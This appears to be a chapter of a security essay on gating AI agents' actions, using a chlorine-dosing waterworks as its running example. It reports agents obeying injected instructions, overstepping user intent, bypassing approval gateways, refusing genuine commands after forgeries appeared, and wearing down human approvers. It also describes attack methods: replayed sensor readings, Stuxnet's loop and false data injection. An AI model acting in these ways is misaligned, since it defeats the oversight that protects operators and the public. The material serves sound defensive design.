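The zeros in the last column were expected, because the tool was a deterministic program that rejected every invalid proof and the models had no way around it in the experiment. The requests are more informative. Two models asked for a forbidden payment about half the time, so a system that relied on their judgment would have paid many false claims. GPT-5.4 and Claude asked far less often, but a designer who relies on that result has to retest after every change of model.

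The tool's refusals also helped the agents recover. After each of 257 refusals, the researchers gave the model an up-to-date record of the true state, and it chose the safe alternative. Because the record gave the models the answer, this result is weak evidence of how they would have behaved without it.

Models had trouble judging proofs by reading about them. Of ten kinds of defect, only the replay of an out-of-date proof greatly reduced requests in at least three of the four models. A model can detect an old date in a text, but it can't tell that a signature is forged unless another program has checked it. In another experiment, signed and delegated approvals made Claude and Nemotron 33 to 42 percentage points more likely to choose the action when the claim was false. The increase was similar when the claim was true, so the approvals didn't help the models tell true claims from false ones.

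Zhu and colleagues also gave the attacker valid signatures. Using 80 tasks and 960 calls to Llama 4 Maverick, they tested policies that required one signer, both of two signers, or any two of three. None of the false claims led to the action when the attacker controlled fewer signers than the authority cut, and all of them did when he controlled exactly that many. The tool behaved correctly throughout, but it could check only the signatures and not the expense.

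The step from 0% to 100% confirms the mechanism but is limited evidence about models in general. The researchers excluded Claude and Nemotron because they failed behavioural checks in the pilot, and those checks may have favoured a model that acts whenever its proof is valid. In an earlier experiment, Nemotron requested the action in 40% to 50% of false cases even when the attacker controlled no signers. Claude requested it in none of those cases, but it also requested only 0.8% of the justified actions under the rule requiring any two of three signers. The cut predicts whether an attacker can construct a valid proof, but not what a model will request or whether an honest request will get through.

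### The waterworks under two designs

So far, the waterworks' policy is based only on the dose. A hijacked agent could therefore raise the dose from 1.0 to 1.5 mg/L, and to 2.0 an hour later, whatever the residual was. Suppose the plant addresses this by having the approver permit an increase only if a fresh reading shows a residual below 0.8 mg/L.

In design A, the pump accepts commands from anyone who has the write credential, and the executor carries out any command with a valid signed approval. This is how the plant has worked up to now. In design B, the pump controller itself raises the dose only after checking the approver's signature on the exact command and the observer's signature on a fresh reading below 0.8 mg/L. It has to check the reading's value as well as the signature, because an honest observer signs high readings too.

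Now suppose the dose is 1.0 mg/L and the true residual is 0.9 mg/L, so no increase is justified. The attacker controls the agent in every case, and the plant has closed the update, recovery and maintenance routes for the moment. The table gives the highest dose the attacker can reach.

| Attacker also controls | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| No other node | 1.0: the approver refuses | 1.0: the approver refuses |
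| Observer | 2.0: a false reading wins real approvals | 2.0: a false reading wins real approvals |
| Approver | 4.0: the executor obeys a false approval | 1.0: the pump sees the true reading |
| Executor | 4.0: the write credential is enough | 1.0: it has neither signature |
| Observer and approver | 4.0 | 4.0: both signatures are valid |
| Observer and executor | 4.0 | 2.0: the honest approver still applies the limit |
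| Approver and executor | 4.0 | 1.0: the pump sees the true reading |

Only the interlock stops the attacks that reach 4.0. An attacker who controls the observer can also hide the overdose by continuing to report a normal residual.

In design A, a compromised executor can ignore the approvals and set the pump. A compromised approver has no write credential, but it can sign an approval for 4.0 mg/L, which the hijacked agent can carry to the executor. The honest executor finds a valid signature, a matching hash and an unused nonce, so it sets the dose. Although the plant has three separate servers, the minimal sufficient coalitions for a dose above the policy limit are {approver} and {executor}, so taking over either one is enough.

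The authority cut for design A is one, which correctly shows that the approver is a weak point. The cut leaves out the executor, which can set the pump without a signature. If the plant also required a second approver's signature, the cut would rise to two, but a compromised executor could still set the pump alone.

Design B removes both of these single points. The only coalition that can exceed the policy limit is now {observer, approver}. But a compromised observer can still cause a needless increase to 2.0 mg/L by itself, even though the pump requires two signatures and the authority cut is two. The approver honestly signs a false claim because its only evidence comes from the observer, which breaks the assumption that honest signers don't support false claims. The approver needs its own evidence, such as a reading from an independent sensor, for its signature to be a full check on the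 observer's claim.

The result for the approver in design B also depends on the residual in the water. If it really is 0.6 mg/L, the honest observer signs a low reading, and an attacker who controls only the approver can combine that reading with an approval for 4.0. The pump controller could prevent this by enforcing the 2.0 limit and the hourly limit itself. Designers should therefore repeat the analysis for each state in which an attacker might choose to act.

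Several published systems for agents have single points like those in design A. In *SecureClaw*, Ma and Schmid (2026) describe an architecture where a policy engine approves requests and only an executor can call outside services. They acknowledge that authorisation "fails completely" if an attacker controls the executor, and that a compromised policy engine can approve forbidden requests. An optional version divides the policy engine between two evaluators, but one malicious evaluator can still submit false results with valid authentication codes, so the second doesn't guarantee a correct decision.

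The gateway in *aiAuthZ* holds the policy, the users' keys and the secrets for outside services in one trust domain. This keeps them away from the agent, but an attacker who takes over the gateway gets all of them. In *AID-Guard*, Tong and colleagues distinguish keys whose theft does limited damage from components whose compromise can defeat the system. A thief with the key that confirms a user's presence can fake that confirmation but not the user's original grant. An attacker who controls the gateway, the database of current permissions or the component that holds the outside credentials can break a core guarantee.

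These systems are still useful against the most likely attack, a hijacked agent. *SecureClaw* let through 4 of 629 prompt-injection attacks on one benchmark and none of 2,000 on another. *AID-Guard* blocked all 44 attacks in a test where the attacker fully controlled the agent, and accepted all 44 matching legitimate requests. Design A gives the waterworks the same kind of protection. A plant that also expects attackers to reach its servers needs something closer to design B.

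Design B, in turn, relies on the pump controller. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026), which describes a scheme for guarding digital assets with several keys, notes that a compromised verifier can accept a transaction without running its checks, no matter how many signatures the rules require. At the waterworks, an attacker who takes over the pump controller can set any dose up to 4.0, and can also remove that limit if the interlock is part of the same software.

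Once the pump checks the two signatures, an attacker can no longer get past them by replacing the executor's software. But someone has to install the observer's and approver's public keys on the pump controller. An engineer who can replace both keys is a minimal sufficient coalition by himself, because he can install his own keys, sign a low reading and an approval for 4.0 mg/L, and send them to the pump.

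## Signing observations

The pump controller in design B checks the observer's signature, but an attacker who has taken over the observer can still get a needless increase to 2.0 mg/L. The signature only stops other parties from forging a reading. To limit what a compromised observer can do, the plant needs more sensors to compare its readings with and must prevent it from writing to the pump.

### What the observer signs

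If the observer signed only the value "0.6", an attacker could replay it a week later or pass it off as a reading from another tank. The observer therefore puts the value and its context into one message and signs the whole message.

| Signed field | Example | What an attacker or a mistake could do without it |
|---|---|---|
| Device identity | Chlorine sensor 2, outlet | Substitution: present a genuine reading from another tank |
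| Value | 0.6 | Forgery: change the number on its way to the approver |
| Unit | mg/L | Misreading: 0.9 mg/L arrives as 0.0009 g/L and looks like almost no chlorine |
| Time of measurement | 10:00:00 | Replay: send last week's low reading |
| Sequence number | 48,213 | Reordering: deliver readings in a misleading order, or leave some out |

The receiver stores the highest sequence number it has accepted from each sensor and rejects any reading whose number isn't higher. This stops simple replays even if the receiver's clock is wrong. Readings still need a timestamp, because an attacker on the network can delay a reading instead of repeating it. For example, an attacker could intercept the 0.6 reading at 10:00, block everything after it and deliver it at 11:00, when the residual has risen to 0.9. The signature would be valid and the sequence number would be the next one due, so only the timestamp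 would show that the reading was an hour old.

Sequence numbers also expose missing readings. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping evidence of what agents did, numbers the records on each channel so that leaving one out creates a visible gap. The gap appears only once a later record arrives, so an attacker who blocks everything from 10:00 onwards leaves no gap. If the observer reports on a fixed schedule, such as once a minute, receivers can treat a missed report as a fault.

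A receiver with an unreliable clock can send the observer a random number and require it in the next signed reading. This shows that the observer signed after the request, but the measurement itself may be older, since a compromised observer could attach the new number to an old value.

The maximum age of a usable reading depends on how fast the water can change. *Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) represents a reading as an interval that contains the true value, and widens the interval as the reading ages. Suppose the chlorine sensor is accurate to within 0.1 mg/L and the residual can change by at most 0.01 mg/L per minute. For a reading of 0.6 mg/L, the interval is 0.50 to 0.70 when the reading is fresh and 0.45 to 0.75 five minutes later. If the gate requires the whole interval to be below 0.8, it can use this reading for just under ten minutes.

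A deliberate change can immediately make a reading out of date. *Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) describes EvidenceNet, a system that decides whether agents have successfully completed a change to a computer network. Every successful configuration command makes all earlier observations stale, and EvidenceNet has to collect them again. The waterworks could likewise discard every residual reading from before the last dose change and wait until the newly dosed water reaches the sensor. Otherwise the agent could use one low reading to justify two dose increases.

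Zhang and colleagues also tested what such checks add. They took evidence that looked satisfactory and gave it the wrong source, swapped in another record, or kept it after a fault had changed the network. A checker that examined only the content accepted all 27 cases. EvidenceNet's fixed rules on source and freshness rejected all 27 and accepted the nine sound cases.

These fields are unreliable without a signature. *Systems-Level Attack Surface of Edge Agent Deployments on IoT* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests on a home where agents control lights and switches through MQTT, a common messaging protocol for connected devices. All 100 audited agent commands carried a sender, a time and an identifier, but nothing enforced those fields. The server that relays the messages also accepted commands with no sender, commands with a false sender, and replays of earlier commands. Messages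 can do harm even when they are recognized as forgeries. After some obviously forged messages appeared, one agent stopped trusting the whole channel and refused its operator's genuine commands until a person confirmed them by another route. With signatures, it could have discarded the forgeries and kept accepting the genuine commands.

### What a signature leaves open

If the observer's key is safe, a valid signature proves that the observer sent this exact reading, but not that the residual is 0.6. Similarly, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that a signed record of an agent's action commits the signer to its accuracy but doesn't prove that the action happened.

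EvidenceNet has the same limit. Its tests misused genuine records, and its design assumes that the routers report truthfully. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a compromised router could report a plausible but false state. A signature on that report would still verify, as the signatures did on the false expense claims in Zhu and colleagues' experiments.

Asking a language model to look for false evidence isn't a reliable remedy. The same researchers prepared 24 sets of evidence, each with a visible defect, such as an observation that a later one contradicted. Two models accepted all 24 sets. A simple rule-based checker rejected them all, but the researchers had written its rules for exactly the four kinds of defect they planted.

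It also matters whose report the approver relies on. *Notarized Agents* (2026) argues that whoever records an event should be independent of whoever is acting, so in its design the service that receives an agent's request signs the receipt. For the same reason, the waterworks relies on the observer's next readings as well as the executor's receipt. EvidenceNet gives some idea of how much new observations add. In 45 replayed network changes, 32 had the intended result. A checker that saw only the command records couldn't confirm any of those 32, while EvidenceNet, which collected new observations, judged all 45 correctly.

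### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, malware that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of an attacker falsifying the readings while damaging the equipment. It targeted Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges processed uranium gas at very low pressure. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks, the earlier of which took over the Siemens controllers of the system that protected the centrifuges.

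1. The malicious code placed itself between the controller's normal program and its electrical inputs and outputs. At first it passed the signals through unchanged.
2. It waited for the plant to run steadily, which could take about 30 days, and then recorded the sensor values. McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, found that it took 21 snapshots, one second apart.
3. It played these 21 seconds back in a loop. The controller's normal program, the software alarms and the operators' screens all received the recorded values.
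4. Meanwhile it closed valves so that gas kept flowing in but couldn't get out, and the pressure rose.
5. It kept the exhaust valves shut. Separate pressure controllers operated these valves, and Langner believes, with some uncertainty, that the code changed the calibration of the pressure sensors so that any pressure looked normal.

How much damage this attack did remains unclear.

Suppose the plant had signed its readings. Whether that would have exposed the attack depends on which device held the signing key.

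| Where the attacker falsifies the reading | If the controller signs | If the sensor signs |
|---|---|---|
| On the network to the control room | Exposed | Exposed |
| Inside the controller, as with the 21-second loop | Hidden | Exposed |
| In the sensor's calibration | Hidden | Hidden |
| At the probe, for example by dipping it in a bucket | Hidden | Hidden |

If the controller had held the key, the malicious code could have put a new time and sequence number on each old value and had the controller sign it, and every check would have passed. If each sensor had signed its own readings, the loop would have repeated the same times and sequence numbers every 21 seconds. The control room could have noticed the repetition if it had checked the signatures itself instead of relying on the controller. The operators could then have shut the plant down, but the signatures wouldn't have kept the valves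 open.

A signature from the sensor wouldn't have exposed the false calibration either, because the value would have been wrong before the sensor signed it. A second pressure gauge with no connection to the controller would have shown the rise.

Stuxnet's later attack changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner found that it suspended the controller's normal program for up to an hour, although most accounts say that it used the same recording trick. The speeds stored in the controller's memory stopped updating, so any screen that displayed them would have kept showing the last normal values. A measurement timestamp from the drive itself would have exposed this. At one stage the attack slowed the centrifuges from 63,000 revolutions per minute to 120, and Langner thinks that experienced staff could have heard the change if they had taken off their ear protection.

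### Comparing independent sensors

The waterworks can install three chlorine sensors, each with its own observer node and signing key. It then needs a way to combine the readings when one may be false.

In Marzullo's method, each sensor reports an interval, and the designers assume in advance that at most *f* of the *n* sensors are faulty. The true value then lies in the intervals of all the correct sensors, of which there are at least *n* − *f*. The method returns the range from the smallest to the largest value that lies in at least *n* − *f* intervals.

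Suppose the three readings are as follows, in mg/L, and at most one sensor is faulty:

- sensor A: 0.50 to 0.70
- sensor B: 0.55 to 0.75
- sensor C: 1.80 to 2.00

The true value has to lie in at least two intervals. A's interval starts at 0.50 and B's at 0.55, so 0.55 is the lowest value that lies in two. A's interval ends at 0.70, and no higher value lies in two, so the true value is between 0.55 and 0.70. C's interval doesn't overlap with this range, so C must be the faulty sensor.

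In *Formal Verification of Marzullo's Sensor Fusion Interval*, Rushby (2002) used proof-checking software to prove that the fusion interval always contains the true value if no more than *f* sensors are faulty.

The policy must also specify how to compare an interval with a limit. Marzullo distinguishes between requiring a condition to hold for every value in the interval and requiring it to hold for at least one. The gate should raise the dose only if every value is below 0.8. An overdose alarm should go off if any value in the interval is too high.

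Under this rule, one compromised observer can't get a needless increase approved. If the true residual is 0.9, the result includes 0.9 whatever one sensor reports, so the gate refuses the increase. The approver and the pump controller should each calculate the result from the signed readings, since otherwise a compromised approver could invent a result. In design B, an attacker would then need to compromise two observers to get the needless increase to 2.0 mg/L, and two observers plus the approver to get 4.0 mg/L while the residual is high.

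A single false reading can still make the result less precise. If C reported 0.00 to 5.00, the result would be 0.50 to 0.75, wider than either honest reading. With one faulty sensor, it takes four sensors to guarantee a result no wider than at least one honest reading. A cheaper solution is to reject any interval wider than the sensor's specification allows.

A small drift in one reading can also make the result jump. If C's reading drifted from 0.76–0.96 down to 0.74–0.94, it would overlap B's, and the top of the result would jump from 0.70 to 0.75. Rushby warns that such jumps can pass through a control system to the machinery. He prefers a variant by Schmid and Schossmaier, which for one faulty sensor takes the second-highest lower end and the second-lowest upper end. Its result in the worked example, 0.55 to 0.75, is slightly less precise but doesn't jump.

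An attacker may control one sensor and block another's messages, so the gate shouldn't count the silent sensor as the one faulty sensor and trust the other two. If one of the two remaining readings may be false, the method returns the whole range from the lowest end of either reading to the highest, and the gate will often have to refuse.

All of this depends on at most one sensor being faulty. The three readings in the example could also occur if the water's residual were 1.9 and an attacker controlled A and B. The method would still return 0.55 to 0.70 and would identify the only accurate sensor as the faulty one.

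### False readings that agree

Power grid operators use a more elaborate cross-check. They measure more quantities than they need, and a program called a state estimator works out which state of the grid fits the measurements best. If the fit is poor, at least one measurement is wrong. In a simplified example, 10 megawatts flow into a junction, and 6 and 4 flow out along two lines. If an attacker changes only the first reading to 13, the change is detectable because 6 and 4 don't add up to 13. But if he also changes the 6 to 9, the readings add up again and this check doesn't detect the attack.

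Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker can do this in any grid that the estimator describes with linear equations. Let *z* be the list of readings, *x* the true state, *H* the matrix that relates them and *e* the small errors of the meters:

*z* = *Hx* + *e*

The estimator calculates an estimate *x̂* and raises an alarm if the mismatch ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖ is too large. An attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c* adds *Hc* to the readings. The estimate becomes *x̂* + *c*, and the mismatch stays exactly the same:

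‖(*z* + *Hc*) − *H*(*x̂* + *c*)‖ = ‖*z* − *Hx̂*‖

In the example, the state consists of the two outgoing flows. To shift the first by 3 and leave the second unchanged, the attacker has to add 3, 3 and 0 to the three readings.

The attacker must know *H* and control every meter whose reading he has to change. Bobba and colleagues (2010) replied in *Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* that operators don't have to protect every meter. They can detect these attacks if and only if the protected meters determine the whole state. At the junction, protecting any two of the three meters is enough, but protecting one isn't. If only the incoming meter is protected, the attacker can report outgoing flows of 9 and 1, which still add up to 10. Dán and Sandberg (2010) then studied which meters to protect first when a grid operator can't afford to protect a full set.

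These cross-checks are much stronger when the meters sign their readings, because an attacker then has to break into every meter whose reading he wants to change. Without signatures, an attacker on the network can change all the readings so that they still agree.

### A read-only path

The observer's connection to the equipment should allow only reading. If it also accepts commands, one node again combines monitoring with execution.

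*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents that were told to cause harm in simulated industrial processes run by real commercial controllers. In 142 of 240 trials the agent managed to read data from the controller, and in 141 of those 142 it also changed data there. This shows that on a controller configured like those in the study, an agent that can read data can almost always change it too. The result doesn't show how agents behave in ordinary work or how many real plants are exposed, because the researchers instructed the agents to attack and deliberately left the controllers writable.

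Detailed readings also helped the attackers. In a comparison on two of the controllers, agents that had changed data relevant to the process went on to achieve the harmful result in 44.2% of cases when given basic process data and in 64.0% when given more detailed data. Zhou and colleagues recommend giving operators detailed monitoring without automatic write permission, but did not test this defence.

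The safest read-only path is physical, such as a separate wire from the sensor to the observer or a one-way link that only carries data out. A read-only account is weaker because the controller has to enforce it, and the attacker may control the controller. A gateway that lets through only a fixed list of read requests is a compromise between the two. EvidenceNet does this in software, rejecting commands that would change a router even if an agent labels them as reads.

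A sensor behind a one-way link can't receive a random number from the approver, so the approver has to rely on the sensor's clock and sequence numbers. Somebody also has to calibrate the sensor, which means writing to it. If Langner is right about Natanz, the controller that received the pressure readings could also change the sensors' calibration. At the waterworks, a technician should calibrate each sensor at the device, through a port that neither the observer nor the executor can reach.

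## Approving actions

Signed readings give the approver evidence about the water, but the approver still has to decide whether to allow a change. At the waterworks, the policy gate makes this decision. Many agent products use a second language model or a person instead.

| Approver | What it can judge | How it fails | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | Whether exact values satisfy written rules | False readings, or a rule that nobody wrote | About a millisecond; it refuses good actions that the rules didn't foresee |
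| Second model | Whether an action fits what the user asked for | Persuasive text, values that are almost right, vague instructions | Often seconds; some wrong refusals |
| Person | Whether an action makes sense, including facts that no sensor reports | Habit, tiredness, a misleading screen | Attention, and a delay if nobody is there |

Actions by equipment that can hurt people should always require the gate's approval. A model or a person can then block an action that the gate has approved, but can't override the gate's refusal.

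### Keeping the gate away from the agent

An attacker who takes over the agent's machine also controls any approval gateway running on it. Running the gateway on another machine avoids this, but gives no protection if the agent can bypass it. *aiAuthZ* describes tests on two agent programs that had kept their built-in tools for running commands, editing files and using the web. The model used those tools to carry out the sensitive action without consulting the gateway. Designers therefore have to remove the built-in tools or put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway.

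The gateway took at most 0.03 ms to decide. Its main drawback was that it refused some legitimate actions. In one set of banking tasks, it allowed payments only to known payees, so it blocked a genuine first payment to a new one. Two models each completed 80% of ordinary tasks, down from 100%.

The gate also shouldn't read the agent's reasons or any other free text, so that the text can't influence its decision. It needs only the sender's identity, the exact action and the state of the world.

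### A door lock with six models and one gate

*Auto-Policy, not Auto-Skill* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of approver on a door lock. A language model played the agent controlling a home's locks. Another agent sent it the message "Unlock the front door", and the model could read the state of the home, unlock the door or decline.

The study used 60 states in which the household's policy forbade unlocking and 60 in which the policy allowed it. Each forbidden state broke a single condition. The model received each forbidden state twice, once with the bare request and once with an added claim, such as "Resident presence has been confirmed." The study tested six configurations: Gemma 31B and Qwen 27B, each with and without reasoning, plus Mistral Small 24B and Llama 3.3 70B. Including repeated runs, it covered 9,510 episodes.

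The researchers compared four safeguards that rely on a model:

- *No rule*: the model simply receives the request.
- *One-line rule*: its instructions add that it should confirm that the resident is home.
- *Full policy in prose*: its instructions give all seven conditions, tell it to read the state first, and warn that a claim doesn't replace the checks.
- *Model checker*: a separate model receives the policy, the state and the message, and answers "allow" or "deny".

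They also put the same requests through Edge SkillGuard, a policy gate that holds the seven conditions in machine-readable form.

| Safeguard | Forbidden requests executed, average | Range across the six configurations | Legitimate requests not executed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 87% | 45.8–100% | 1% |
| One-line rule | 91% | 82.5–100% | 4% |
| Full policy in prose | 25% | 6.7–88.3% | 17% |
| Model checker | 18% | 2.5–47.5% | 9% |
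| Policy gate | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 177 of the 183 wrongful unlocks with the full policy, the model had read the forbidden state before it opened the door, so most of these errors didn't come from missing information. Models were especially likely to accept values that were nearly right. They accepted 69% of values that differed only in capital letters, 50% of those with an extra space or character, and 33% of sensor readings that were one or two seconds too old, but only 14% of clearly different values. Capitalization can matter because Manager_Agent and manager_agent can be two different accounts.

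Some models unlocked the door more often in forbidden cases after a claim of permission. Under the one-line rule, Gemma with reasoning unlocked it in 46 of 60 forbidden cases after a bare request and in 55 after a claim. Mistral with no rule went from 2 to 53. Mistral's increase is harder to interpret, because in the other 58 cases with a bare request it had stopped after producing a message that it lacked the tools to proceed.

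With random sampling turned on, as it is in most products, Mistral and Llama also each changed their decision on 26 of the 60 forbidden states between runs with the full policy. An attacker could therefore repeat a refused request until the model approved it.

In a further test on a small home computer, the gate enforced five policies for locks, a siren and a camera. It blocked all 682 forbidden requests and admitted all 150 authorised ones, taking about 1 ms for each. Models applying the prose policy took between 0.4 and 5.4 seconds per episode. The researchers generated the forbidden requests from the policies' own conditions, so the perfect score shows that the gate enforces its rules but doesn't test whether the rules are right. The best current models would probably make fewer mistakes than the ones tested, which were small enough to run locally.

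The same small models were much better at writing rules than at applying them. The researchers asked each configuration to translate the five policies from prose into conditions for the gate. Of the 30 results, 28 were correct at the first attempt and the other two were correct after one error message. Mistral had opened the door in 88% of forbidden cases when given the prose policy, but it translated all five policies correctly. A model can therefore help write a policy before any attacker's message arrives, and a program can then apply it.

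### The door policy, condition by condition

To get the door open, an agent needs a *lease*, a limited permission that the household's root agent issues. The gate checks the lease and the state of the home against seven conditions:

1. The root agent issued the lease, so the requesting agent can't have written its own.
2. The lease names the agent that sent the request. The gate takes the sender's identity from the server that relays the messages and ignores any name inside the message.
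3. The lease covers exactly the action of unlocking the front door. A lease for the back door fails, and so does one with a wildcard for all doors.
4. The lease carries the current version number of the home's state. When that number changes, all older leases lapse.
5. The evidence that the resident is present comes from a phone, a camera or the door button. A television or a guest's phone doesn't count.
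6. That evidence is less than 30 seconds old. A reading from exactly 30 seconds ago fails, as does one with a time in the future.
7. The home is not in vacation or lockdown mode.

Conditions 5 and 6 make permission depend on evidence that the resident is physically present. When the researchers removed these conditions, the gate admitted all 24 test requests in which that evidence was old or unacceptable.

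The first six conditions are guards, which must all hold, and a guard fails if its field is missing. The seventh is a deny condition, which blocks the request only if it matches. If the home's mode is missing from the record, the deny condition doesn't match, so the door can open while the family is on holiday. Rewriting it as a guard that requires a mode other than vacation or lockdown would block the request when the mode is missing.

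Some agent systems rewrite their own instructions to work faster, and an automatic rewrite could drop a safety condition. Zhan and colleagues therefore let automatic updates only tighten a policy. The new policy Π′ may admit a request only if the old policy Π would have admitted it too:

Π′ admits a request ⟹ Π admits it

A program checks whether an update only tightens the policy by comparing the conditions one by one. An update may shorten the 30-second limit to 15 seconds or accept only the door button as evidence, but extending the limit to 120 seconds or dropping the version check needs the owner's approval. In a test, the models in the six configurations wrote all 24 updates requested of them, twelve that tightened the policy and twelve that loosened it. The program accepted all the updates that tightened the policy and rejected the rest.

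A tighter limit isn't always safer, however. A limit of one second would lock the resident out. At the waterworks, an automatic update that cut the maximum dose to zero would pass the check and leave the water without chlorine, so the engineers should also set a value below which no update can lower the maximum.

Three attacks still work because the gate sees nothing wrong:

- *A compromised issuer.* An attacker who controls the root agent can issue a valid lease for an unsafe command.
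- *Faked physical evidence.* A thief can hold a stolen phone near the door, relay the phone's Bluetooth signal from elsewhere or replay video to the camera.
- *A bad policy.* If the owner left out a condition, the gate admits whatever that condition would have blocked.

### What a second model can add

Fixed rules work poorly when approval depends on what a user meant. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to clean up old branches (old versions of the code), and the agent is about to delete copies on a server shared with colleagues. Every value in the command may be valid, so the approver has to judge whether the programmer meant to include the shared copies.

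Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that decides whether to approve the actions of the company's coding agent. The model sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the model into a bad decision. It also removes tool results because they may contain injected instructions.

The check has a fast first stage that blocks anything doubtful and a slower second stage that reasons about whatever the first flagged. On 10,000 real commands, the second stage cut wrong refusals from 8.5% to 0.4%. But on 52 real cases where an agent overstepped its instructions, it raised the share missed from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but then treated a vague instruction as consent.

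A model also needs an accurate description of the action it is approving. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested 15 language models as approvers of agents' requests. In one request, the agent asked to email a report to the user's boss and secretly added a blind copy to an attacker. All 15 models approved it based on the agent's own description, but all 15 refused it when shown a card that trusted software had produced from the actual command. Across the study's attacks, the card raised the share caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

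These results are much better than those of the small checkers in the door study, but an attacker with many tries can still get through. A checker may also make the same mistakes as the agent if both use the same model. At the waterworks, a second model could help by stopping a dose change that contradicts a maintenance note, as long as any change it approves still needs the gate's approval.

### How people answer permission prompts

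According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in Anthropic's earlier account. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

In one experiment, a research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful because they weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic, which compared them with a model check, sells that check. Still, the model blocked 937 of the same commands. People caught only six that it had allowed, so requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943.

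Some users stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, and the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the system had approved the action automatically, often because the user had switched prompts off to avoid answering hundreds per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns against treating repeated approvals as a sign of growing trust, since they may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. It suggests that prompts show whether the user can undo the action.

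Letting users write rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action separately. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

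The second group saw fewer prompts, an average of 10.9 instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points less of the agent's overreach. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and an "ask" rule doesn't block an action but prompts the user to decide later. They had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through.

An agent can also wear a person down on purpose. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, flooding the approver with requests succeeded 45% to 60% of the time, even with accurate cards. The approver was a computer model of a person, so the exact figures mean little. Still, some defences are easy to add. The system can limit how often an agent may ask, merge duplicate requests and lock out an agent after repeated refusals.

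This suggests that the waterworks should ask people for approval rarely, and only on important matters. The gate can handle ordinary dose changes. An engineer should see a request only when the gate can't assess it, such as a change to the policy. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Its users also seem to think more carefully about larger questions, since they reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents but only 3% of individual prompts. Some may have rejected a plan only because they preferred another.

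### What an approval has to name

Approving a session, a tool or a general plan leaves the agent free to choose the details afterwards. European payment rules have long dealt with the same problem. Kodathala and colleagues explain that the code authorising a remote payment must depend on the amount and payee shown to the payer, and that changing either invalidates the code.

An approval for a device should name the exact action, its target, its parameters, the observation behind it, an expiry time and a nonce. For the ten o'clock change at the waterworks, it could look like this:

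| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Action | Set dose |
| Target | Chlorine pump 1 |
| Parameters | From 1.0 to 1.4 mg/L |
| Observation | Chlorine sensor 2, reading 48,213: 0.6 mg/L at 10:00:00, with the hash of the signed reading |
| Policy | Version 12, with the hash of the policy file |
| Expiry | 10:05:00 |
| Nonce | 8f21c07e5b94d3a6 |
| Signature | The approver's, over all the fields above |

The approval includes the starting dose because the same command can be safe from one dose and unsafe from another. If an operator lowers the dose to 0.8 at 10:02, setting it to 1.4 would raise it by 0.6, which exceeds the hourly limit of 0.5. The executor can detect the change by comparing the starting dose in the approval with the pump's current setting.

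Naming the observation lets other nodes check the evidence. If the plant compares several sensors, the approval should list all of their readings. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a design for controlling agents' financial risk, applies the same idea more generally: each approval contains a hash of all the facts behind the decision, and the executor can't use the approval once those facts have changed. At the waterworks, this rule would be too strict for the residual, which constantly varies slightly, so the gate needs to accept a range of values instead. The approval must also expire before the reading becomes too old to use, and 10:05 is early enough for that.

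The executor should mark the nonce as spent before it sends the command. Otherwise an attacker could interrupt the pump's confirmation and make the executor repeat a command that had already worked. *Agenra* (2026), a language for writing agents' permissions, also marks the nonce first. The nonce stays spent even if the command fails, so a second attempt needs a new approval.

These fields show what the approver's key signed, but not that a human approver understood it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the intent gap and argues that more cryptography can't close it.

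### When two people have to approve

Some actions are serious enough to need two approvals. IEC 62443, a family of security standards for industrial control systems, calls this dual approval. CENELEC's *EN IEC 62443-4-2:2019/prAA:2026* (2026), a draft amendment to the European version, requires devices to support dual approval for actions that could seriously affect essential functions, such as changing a set point (a target value, like the chlorine dose) in a critical process.

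The requirement applies only at the highest of four security levels, which is meant to protect against highly motivated attackers with extensive resources. According to the draft, plants typically don't use dual approval where safety depends on an immediate response, as in an emergency shutdown. At the waterworks, a single operator should be able to stop the pump.

The draft doesn't require both approvers to be people. A similar NIST control requires two authorised individuals. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization*, on myctrl.tools, says organisations should consider rotating the duty to make collusion harder.

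Two people who approve out of habit can still miss most dangerous commands. Suppose each catches 13.6% of them, as the testers did, and their mistakes are independent. Together they catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. The real figure may be lower, because a command that looks harmless to one person will often look harmless to the other. The waterworks should therefore save dual approval for rare decisions that both people have time to examine, such as raising the maximum dose or replacing a signing key.

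### The Bybit theft

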